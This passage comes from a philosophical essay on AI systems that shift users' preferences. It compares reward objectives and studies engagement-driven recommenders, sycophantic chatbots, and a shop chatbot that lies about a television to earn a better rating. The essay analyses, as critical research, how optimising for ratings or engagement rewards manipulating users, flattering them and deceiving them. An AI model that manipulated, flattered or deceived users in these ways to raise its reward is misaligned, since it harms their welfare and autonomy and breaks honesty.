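Charlie's case is less realistic but shows more clearly how this can happen. He aims to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims to. An assistant that goes by his initial preferences will make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, because he will then drink two. This outcome scores 0 by his initial preferences, up from −1, but −5 by his new, more anxious ones.

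Initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy, judged by those preferences, is to keep him one and to convert him back if his views change. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording his preferences again every year might not help, because he would ask for the same thing each time.

### Eight objectives

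Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In this table, R(t; θ) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t; θₜ) |
| Final | Σ R(t; θₙ) |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the states she might have been in at t if the system had done nothing |
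| Constrained | Σ R(t; θₜ), but only with policies under which her cognitive state develops as it would have if the system had done nothing |
| Myopic | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ*), where θ* is one cognitive state chosen as the right one |
| Pareto | No single sum: every reachable self must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none |

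Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have an objective similar to the real-time objective, since people click according to what they want at that moment. As Bob's case shows, such a system can score higher on its objective by changing what people will want later.

The final objective counts only the person's view at the end. It resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people judge a response only after reading it. The rationale is that people judge best in hindsight, but this objective gives the system even more reason to influence them, because their earlier objections don't count at all. Converting Bob raises the system's score within a single step, since he then looks back on the conversion and rates it at 100. This incentive may help explain why language models flatter their users. For Derek, the best policy is to keep him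 writing until the last step and then let him stop, because his old ambition then returns and he approves of the years he hated.

Developers who fit a reward function to someone's preferences and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions approximate the initial objective. The main dangers are lock-in and Derek's misery.

Some research on recommender systems uses something like the natural-shift objective, which allows for the ways people would have changed anyway. But a system with this objective wouldn't try to help anyone change for the better. It also wouldn't help Derek. He would keep his ambition if left alone, so the system would still push him into poetry.

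The constrained objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, protects Derek because it rules out any policy that changes how his preferences develop. But it also rules out most useful help, and in most of their examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click is myopic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also be myopic if it treats each response as a separate step. A myopic system has no incentive to change people now for a later gain, but it can still change them by accident or for an immediate gain. It also can't plan ahead for their benefit.

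Attempts to correct for people's biases resemble the privileged objective, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This objective is fine if θ* is the right standard, but someone has to choose θ*. A system that follows θ* may still lead the person's own preferences away from it, as Derek's assistant does if his ambition is the standard.

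Carroll and colleagues also propose the Pareto objective, which allows influence only if all the person's possible selves accept the result. Under this objective, the system does nothing for either Bob or Diana. In Bob's case, showing him even one conspiracy theory would make the outcome worse according to his original view.

The requirement is stricter than the multi-self Pareto criterion applied to the late-night episode, because it includes selves that may never exist. Suppose Bob would resent being recommended a good doctor if he were a conspiracy theorist. If the system could turn him into one, the recommendation fails the test, even if the system never does so. Expanding a system's ability to change people can therefore reduce the help it is permitted to give them.

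### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours influence in many cases besides Bob's. Their theorem covers a finite process with no randomness and two cognitive states, in which some action moves the person permanently from one state to the other. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. If

r̄(some policy after the change) > r̄(best policy without the change),

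then over any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. This is because changing her has a limited cost, while the benefit keeps accumulating. If she would rate her life at 12 per step after the change and 10 without it, even a one-off cost of 1,000 is recovered after 500 steps. (Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because he changes back when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.)

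A shorter planning horizon prevents some manipulation. A system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten, and it may not have time to make up the reward it loses by starting a quicker one. But other forms of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks one step ahead will use it and one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to get people addicted.

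The better policy can even change more than once as the horizon lengthens. In one constructed example, doing nothing yields a reward of 1 per step, while influence yields −10 twice and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer would need to know all these rewards to choose a safe horizon.

### Narrow and broad objectives

The real-time and myopic objectives are closest to the narrow constraint, since both score each step by the preferences the person has at that time. But the narrow constraint implies at most that, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, an evening of conspiracy theories goes no worse for him than an evening without them. It doesn't compare that evening with the one he would have had as his original self, so it doesn't imply that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. The real-time objective makes this comparison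 by adding up ratings from both selves, and it favours converting him as a result.

The constrained objective adds up ratings in the same way but doesn't let the system gain by changing them. The natural-shift objective also evaluates each step by preferences for that time, but the person may never have those preferences.

The initial, final and privileged objectives are broad, because in each a single outlook determines how good every step was. They resemble the strong broad constraint, and it is similarly hard to explain why one time should have authority over the rest. The Pareto objective resembles the weak broad constraint, since both require a person's selves to agree.

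### Does it help people to make them easier to satisfy?

Even if all of a person's ratings were on one scale, it would be unclear whether raising them by changing her preferences was good for her. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being married, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He is then offered a pill that would replace all his desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. More of his desires would be satisfied over his whole life if he took it, so the pill is good for him if wellbeing is just the total satisfaction of desires.

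The new desires make this case sound worse than it might otherwise. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World* discusses a more neutral choice, in which Faith can become an astronaut or take a pill and become a pilot. Either way, she will spend a long future wanting to do what she is doing. If all else is equal, her welfare will be the same, so anyone who thinks only welfare matters to her choice must say she has as much reason to take the pill as not to. A desire theorist can avoid this by holding that her future good is what she would want *now* if she foresaw all the consequences. But then her present desires determine what is good for her in a future when she may no longer have them.

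Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that no preference-based measure can avoid this difficulty. He distinguishes *limited* preferences, which rank situations while one's outlook stays the same, from *extended* preferences, which also rank the outlooks one might have. If a hedonist's taste changes from fish to steak, only her limited preferences change. She still wants whichever dinner she would enjoy most, so there is no conflict about what is good for her.

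Paul is a struggling artist whose extended preferences would change if he became a banker. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best, he now gives his own life 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's values 0.3. If he became that banker, he would give that life 1. If we judge each life by the values he holds while leading it, becoming a banker raises his score from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. If we judge both lives by his present values, becoming a banker lowers his score to 0.3, but we would be judging the banker by values he no longer holds.

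Averaging over time doesn't avoid the problem. If Paul has an artist's values for 30 years and a banker's for 10, an average weighted by time might imply that evening classes in art appreciation would make Paul the banker better off, though he sees no value in them. Voorhoeve suggests using a list of goods that people with different values can accept, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and success in one's main projects. It would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want. The usual objection is that a list doesn't fully respect people's own views of what is good for them, but if Voorhoeve is right, no preference-based measure does either.

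On such a list, Arneson's pill looks bad mainly because he would lose his family and friends. That seems a better explanation than denying that new desires can ever benefit anyone. If satisfying a desire were good for people only when they would have had that desire anyway, Arneson should refuse the pill, but a child who learned to love music would gain nothing from that love in itself. The list gives a less clear answer about Faith, since being a pilot may be just as good as being an astronaut. Perhaps that is right, and her reason to refuse the pill is that she cares about space, not that refusing would be better for her.

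### Legitimate changes of values

Some changes of values are plainly acceptable. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the examples of a woman who stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about how much animals matter morally, a man who comes to value compassion as well as courage, and a woman who decides that honesty also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann argues that people can't avoid such changes, because they keep meeting situations they have never thought about. People also seek such changes deliberately. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes *aspiration*, in which someone works towards valuing something, such as fine cooking, before she can fully appreciate what is good about it.

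*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems shouldn't cause illegitimate changes to people's values and shouldn't prevent legitimate ones. A system that froze people's values would meet the first requirement but not the second. Converting Bob seems to violate the first, and reward lock-in could violate the second.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better. This is an advantage, since a person's earlier and later selves often disagree about which values are better. A plausible test is whether the person directs the change herself and can stop or reverse it. Someone who reads poetry for months in the hope of learning to love it passes easily, while someone who learns to love it through a sect's psychological pressure does not. Recommender systems often fall in between, because nobody forces a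 viewer to watch, but she may not have set out to acquire the taste, and the design may make it hard to stop.

The model Carroll and colleagues use can't represent this test directly, because people in it rate steps, not changes from one cognitive state to another. They suggest allowing ratings of such changes, which would bring the model closer to Voorhoeve's extended preferences. But extended preferences can change too, so a system might alter someone's views about which changes are acceptable.

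A legitimate change in preferences can still be bad for the person. Someone could reflect carefully, with no outside pressure, and talk herself into a career that makes her miserable. Legitimacy may limit what a system should do to people, but it doesn't measure how well their lives go.

### When the intervention changes the judge

Another way to decide which influence is acceptable is to ask the people it affects. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. A nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". On the usual reading, this means the judgement they would make afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence and were thinking clearly.

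L. A. Paul and Sunstein have pointed out that this test has a problem when the nudge changes people's values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding whether to adopt a child.

| Happy Parent | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad that it did, but only because the nudge gave him new values. He didn't want to be a parent when the government intervened. Arneson's pill would pass the test in the same way.

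It seems natural to ask people both before and after. Pettigrew gives a second case to show that this isn't enough.

| Unhappy Parent | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

A person might always prefer being a parent, whether or not he has a child. But he would give his life a score of 12 as a parent and 120 without a child, even though he would slightly regret not having one. Pettigrew thinks he would be better off without a child, despite the regret.

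Unhappy Parent is also a problem for the Pareto objective. If the person stays childless when the system does nothing, all his possible selves prefer a policy that gets him to adopt a child, so the objective favours that policy. Requiring agreement between selves therefore doesn't guarantee that influence is harmless, for much the same reason that Bykvist rejects Dominance. Carroll and colleagues object that the real-time objective can reject a policy every self considers best, but in this case rejecting it seems right.

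Pettigrew would ask before and after the nudge, but use his weighted average each time. If the present self has three times the weight of the future one, adopting scores 38 for Happy Parent and staying childless scores 12, so the nudge can be legitimate. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores 99 and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge can't be legitimate.

These verdicts are sensible, but the method can still favour changing people to make them easier to please. In Happy Parent, adoption would score higher beforehand if the later rating were anything above 24. Giving the future self less weight would raise this threshold but not remove it, so the method could still favour a pill that made Arneson enthusiastic enough.

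The nudger also has to know the weights, and many people have never settled on any. Pettigrew argues that a government shouldn't exploit this by choosing people's ends for them, because he worries about letting an actor with great power over people's lives also shape what they want. He doesn't rest the argument on autonomy, because people might reflect on their new ends and endorse them. His worry about power seems to apply equally to a company whose system talks to millions of people every day.

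### Limits on influence instead of unanimity

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the Pareto objective would often recommend inaction, partly because inaction always meets the requirement to be no worse than inaction. That alone isn't a problem, since the objective would still prefer any policy that was better for some selves and worse for none. The real difficulty is that selves with very different values rarely agree on anything better, as Bob and Diana show.

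Kanwal and Tran think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so they propose to limit it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing over time, subject to five conditions:

- *Inner coherence*: conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: her dissatisfaction, judged by her preferences at the end, stays below a limit.
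- *Bounded influence*: her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The condition about beliefs is an improvement because it allows the proposal to treat Bob and Diana differently, which the Pareto objective can't do. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while exercise has no such effect on Diana.

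Arneson's pill is harder to exclude. The person who takes it needn't believe anything false afterwards, his few simple desires may not conflict, and he will endorse the result. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective and the original "as judged by themselves" test, because the system has changed the person who judges. If the system knows exactly what the pill does, empowerment may not apply either. That leaves bounded influence as almost the only basis for excluding the pill.

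To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran take the distance at each step between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and add up these distances:

J = Σ d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the baseline]).

J, the sum of the distances, must stay below a limit B, and no single distance may exceed a second limit. A small change that lasts can therefore add more to J than a large one that fades. A shift of 1 that lasts 600 months adds 600, while a shift of 50 that lasts one month adds 50. A lasting love of reading could use up more of B than a month of fanaticism, although the second limit might rule out the fanaticism.

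Using *expected* preferences creates a further problem. Suppose θ is a position on a political scale and the baseline is 0. If a system moved someone to −10 or +10 with equal probability, their expected position would be 0, so J would be 0 even though they were certain to become an extremist. Averaging the distance from the baseline, instead of measuring the distance between averages, would fix this.

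The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that how people would have been without the system is a poor baseline when they would have been addicted or violent. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also leave the limits open and present the five conditions as one possible set. If B is 0 and the baseline is doing nothing, the system can't shift the person's expected preferences at all, which makes it nearly as cautious as the constrained objective. If B is large enough, the system can give Arneson the pill.

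Within those limits, the system is supposed to maximise the person's true wellbeing, which Kanwal and Tran say includes preference satisfaction and objective aspects of flourishing. To estimate Paul's wellbeing, the system would still have to decide how much weight to give the artist's 0.3 relative to the banker's 1.

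## Learned objectives that match no one's welfare

An estimate that used either the artist's 0.3 or the banker's 1 would at least reflect a judgement that Paul makes at some point in his life. But developers can also end up with an objective that reflects no judgement he ever makes, even if they only wanted to give him what he prefers.

### What tracking someone's welfare requires

A learned objective tracks a person's welfare if it ranks her options as her wellbeing does. Let r(a) be the score it gives to option a. The objective tracks her wellbeing at time t if, in the cases where the system will use it,

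r(a) > r(b) exactly when W(a, t) > W(b, t).

To track her lifetime wellbeing, the objective must meet the same condition with L in place of W. A hedonist and a desire theorist could both accept this condition and disagree only about which objectives meet it.

If the system also takes risks on her behalf, it can choose badly even when its objective ranks her options correctly. Suppose three options are worth 0, 4 and 5 to her, and the objective scores them 0, 1 and 5. The system would then choose a coin toss between the best and worst options, which scores 2.5 on average, over the middle option, which scores 1. But the toss is worth an average of 2.5 to her, and the middle option is worth 4.

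When a system searches for the option that scores best, high accuracy on test comparisons is fairly weak evidence that its objective tracks anyone's welfare in the cases where the system will use it. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 replies and sends the one with the highest score. If the objective puts the worst reply first and ranks the rest correctly, it orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but the user still gets the worst reply.

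### Pooling different moods

Omar has a voice assistant that can chat to him or stay silent. On half of his evenings he wants company, and on the other half he wants quiet. Whichever he wants is worth 10 to him, and the other is worth 0. His recorded choices split 50–50, so, as with Nora's coffee and tea, a static model gives chat and silence the same score, although he is never indifferent between them.

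The assistant could also play the radio softly, which is his second choice in both moods. If he always picks what he prefers at the time, each option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all three get the same score. But his choices would be the same whether the radio was worth 9 to him in both moods or only 1. For an assistant that can't tell his mood, the radio is the best choice if it is worth 9 and the worst if it is worth 1, because chat and silence are each worth 5 on average.

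Omar's mood is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the learned objective. The date is another example if people's preferences depend on the day of the week or the month and the objective ignores it. They prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the options' average values, even with unlimited data.

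They also prove that if every pair comes up equally often, the standard method's fitted scores instead rank options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The two rankings match, roughly, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have had more actual ones.

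The theorem also covers people whose preferences form a cycle over the day. Suppose a woman ranks three ways to spend a free hour as follows, and a third of the data comes from each time of day.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | run | read | call a friend |
| Afternoon | read | call a friend | run |
| Evening | call a friend | run | read |

Suppose a woman prefers running to reading, reading to calling, and calling to running, each two times out of three. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal. Bykvist's Pairwise Dominance produced a cycle from preferences like these. The Borda count avoids the cycle by producing a tie, but she has a strict ranking at every hour of the day.

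Borda counts also depend on which other options people compare. Suppose that late in the evening, which supplies 60% of the data, the woman with the television ranks an episode first, sleep second and a shopping channel last. In the morning, which supplies the other 40%, she ranks sleep first, the episode second and the shopping channel last. The episode has the highest Borda count. But if she is so annoyed with herself in the morning that she ranks the episode below even the shopping channel, sleep has the highest count, even though she still prefers the episode to sleep in the evening and sleep to the episode in the morning.

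| | Borda count, episode second in the morning | Borda count, episode last in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sleep | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shopping channel | 0 | 0.2 |

Sleep now comes first, although she chooses between sleep and the episode exactly as before. If nobody had asked her about the shopping channel, the episode would have come first in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. Similarly, a person who expects to disagree with herself tonight could exaggerate her preferences this morning.

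Counting wins also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a daily reminder to take medicine is a slight nuisance on four days out of five, worth −1, and prevents a missed dose on the fifth, worth 50. On average, the reminder is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 a day. But if the patient says each day whether she would rather have had the reminder, she will say no 80% of the time, and a system trained on her answers will drop it.

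Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average values if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, and a mild technical condition holds. Small fluctuations in how much someone likes each of several songs might vary in this way. Omar's moods don't, because they make chat better and silence worse at the same time and may hardly affect the radio.

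The same paper tests pooling on a real dataset for training chatbots. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers then collected pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An objective trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. That last result follows from neither standard, and nobody had decided how to trade one off against the other.

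### When a compromise is legitimate

An objective can differ from a person's preferences at every moment and still track their welfare. Suppose Omar has to sign a one-year lease on a flat in a lively street, a silent street or one in between. The flat in between is worth 9 to him in both moods. On the additive view, it is the best flat for his year, even though it is never his first choice. Pettigrew's weighted averages can recommend compromises of this kind, which is not a flaw in them.

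Even the equal scores for chat and silence are correct for some purposes. If someone had to set the assistant permanently to one or the other, each would be worth 5 to Omar on average, so it wouldn't matter which they chose. The scores are wrong when the assistant could find out his mood, for instance by asking him.

Whether a compromise is legitimate depends partly on whether one decision has to serve several selves. If it does, the compromise should reflect how much each self stands to gain or lose, and someone should be able to defend the weights. Fitted scores can meet these conditions by luck, but they often reflect how frequently a person wanted something rather than how much it mattered to her, and their weights often depend on when the developers collected the data.

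### Engagement and regret

A company can also collect all its data at one kind of moment, such as when people decide whether to keep watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

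In their model, the platform wants only to make its users better off, so greed can't explain what goes wrong. A user looks at one item after another. Part of her is impulsive and part is reflective, and the model treats the reflective part's preferences as her real ones. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead of looking at an item.
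- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her.
- p is the probability that an item draws her on to the next one before she considers leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

The expected number of items she looks at is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected welfare from the visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

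In both formulas, the first term covers the items she sees while she is interested, and the second covers those she sees afterwards because she can't stop. If the second formula gives a negative number, she doesn't visit at all. With v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
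| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of happier users would keep raising p until it reached 0.75, where she gets nothing out of her visits. If it raised p any further, its most engaged user would suddenly quit.

Longer visits can also mean that she is better off. If the platform kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.875 by offering content that held her interest for longer, she would again look at 8 items, but the visit would be worth 4.8 to her. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by the length of her visits.

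Often, content that is harder to put down is also better. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. Her welfare is then highest, at 4 per visit, when p is 0.5 and she looks at 6 items. Engagement is highest when p is about 0.87, where she looks at between 11 and 12 items and her welfare is back to 0. In this example, engagement is a good guide to welfare only until p reaches 0.5.

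The model is optimistic in one way, because the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth and so never visits at an expected loss. Someone who always believed she would watch just one video could do much worse. But the model gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive part gets, and someone who counted it would find less to regret. The platform can't easily appeal to the narrow constraint either. That constraint concerns what a person picks over something else, and a user who moves on automatically hasn't compared the next item with leaving.

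*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) criticises preference data more generally for mixing people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

How far engagement departs from what people say they want seems to depend on the content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

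They rated the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Those political tweets expressed much more anger than the ones in the chronological list (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at total time, or even at average ratings, would have missed the problem with political tweets.

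The researchers also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement timeline, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. What users say they want is also a momentary preference, and people might be better off sometimes reading things they would rather not see.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The participants blamed algorithms that put engagement above quality. The researchers excluded people without this gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

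If engagement ranking made people much worse off, we might expect a different ranking to improve their wellbeing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension changed which posts participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, for example by moving up posts that showed compassion or curiosity. A control group kept the platforms' usual rankings.

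Averaged across the five alternatives, hostility towards the other political party fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

This is some evidence against the idea that engagement ranking does large harm that almost any well-meaning alternative would undo. But most of the alternatives were designed to reduce polarisation, so the result doesn't test ranking by what users say they want. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual rankings whenever they used their phones.

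### Flattering answers

Training chatbots on people's ratings carries a similar risk. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training can lead to *sycophancy*, where a model agrees with its users or flatters them too much.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sycophancy is a predictable result of this kind of training. A rater can say straight away whether an answer was pleasant, but regret or a damaged friendship may take weeks to appear, and it is then hard to tell which of many answers contributed to it. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was overly flattering and which the company then withdrew. The withdrawal shows that a developer can release a model that it soon considers too eager to please, though it doesn't on its own show that users' ratings caused the flattery.

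Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common such answers are and how they affect people. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

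In one of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. For some the model endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people considered imagined conflicts, had similar results. Telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

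An objective fitted to these ratings would favour the flattering model. Whether the flattered participants were worse off is less clear, because the researchers measured judgements and intentions, not wellbeing. Someone who stops apologising to a bullying relative may be better off. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the disapproving model may have caused some of the difference by making people feel guiltier than they otherwise would have.

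*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral model did. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result is a reason for caution about how much of Cheng and colleagues' findings is explained by flattery rather than criticism.

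Many people choose flattery even when they can compare it with the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic model. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. Both may be sensible reasons, but a single count of choices combines them.

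### Weeks of use

The best way to test whether momentary ratings track anything longer-term is to follow people over time. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model about personal matters, such as relationships or habits. The others formed a control group without AI.

After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic model reported feeling more understood, being in a better mood and finding the conversation more helpful than those who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. There was no significant difference in how much time people spent with others, how understood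 they felt by others, or how humble they were about their own opinions.

The difference of 0.19 points is small, and it comes from a measure that the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. Participants' conversations with friends may have become worse, or the conversations may have stayed the same while participants began comparing them with a chatbot that never disagreed. The researchers' analysis favours the second explanation, because the drop in satisfaction was associated with how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as other people did. If so, the two groups may have rated similar friendships by different standards, much as Bob rated conspiracy theories differently before and after his conversion. A hedonist would still count it as a loss if participants enjoyed their friends less, but someone who thinks friendship is good in itself might say that they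 had lost very little so far.

Participants may well have been better off during each flattering conversation. If so, their ratings tracked their temporal wellbeing during the conversation but did not reflect their lower satisfaction outside it.

Other evidence on longer use is mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI but their wellbeing didn't improve. A null result like this is reassuring about harm, but it counts against using people's ratings to measure lasting benefit, since those ratings don't track wellbeing if people consistently rate one assistant above another and are no better off for using it.

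*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the immediate benefits and later risks of using AI. It reports that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have moderate social networks, and that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make someone more confident in the real one. It also reports risks of emotional dependence and social withdrawal. In a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who rated the AI after each case would have recorded the time it saved, but no single case would have shown her that her skills were declining. Denton and colleagues don't attribute all such effects to training on momentary ratings, and some would probably occur with any AI that saved people effort.

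### When the rater is someone else

Some ratings come from users, but developers also pay people to compare answers to questions that somebody else asked. Suppose a rater prefers a cautious answer about changing careers, and the person who asked would have done better with a bold one. The fitted objective then reflects what the rater prefers for a stranger. It doesn't track the stranger's welfare or the rater's, since the answer doesn't affect the rater's life.

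Other people's judgements can still be useful. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment will help. But the reason to trust her is that she knows what tends to be good for patients, and her preference for a treatment isn't enough. People may also have higher ideals for others than for themselves. Kim and colleagues asked participants to put together a news feed for an imagined person. The participants considered the result more satisfying and of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement, but none of them had to use it themselves.

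Even when all the raters are users, the people most affected may be a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of customers have this preference, the fitted objective scores answers higher when they leave the information out, although it matters a great deal to some of the other 20%.

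The arithmetic is the same as with the medicine reminder, but there the same patient bears both the nuisance and the missed dose, so a weighted average over her days is at least an attempt to estimate how well her life goes. Here, the student who never hears about the grant gets nothing from the slightly shorter answers that other applicants read, so an average over all applicants doesn't describe how well any one of them fares.

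Some people affected by a system never use it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants talked to the model about a quarrel they had had with a friend, relative or colleague, and then rated the model. The other person in the quarrel could not rate it. If flattery makes the participant less likely to apologise, that person may lose more than the participant does. An objective fitted to the participants' ratings would omit this loss, even if it tracked the participants' own welfare perfectly.

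## Hindsight, reflection and direct measures of wellbeing

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated the model as soon as the conversation ended, before they had spoken to the other person in the quarrel. A month later, some of them might have wished it had talked them into apologising. One way to improve such ratings is to collect them later, when people know what the advice led to.

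### Ratings with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to rely on her own prediction of how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence this prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing. If it claims that one of the televisions is 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects

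0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

from buying it. Her immediate rating therefore favours the lie, although the television will turn out to be worth −1.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters the consequences before they answer. Letting people act on bad advice could harm them, so a language model plays the shopper and simulates what happens next:

1. The researchers generate a shopping task with three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the features, but the shopper has to ask about them.
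2. The simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and picks one of the options or none.
3. The simulation reveals the outcome, such as whether the television is 8K.
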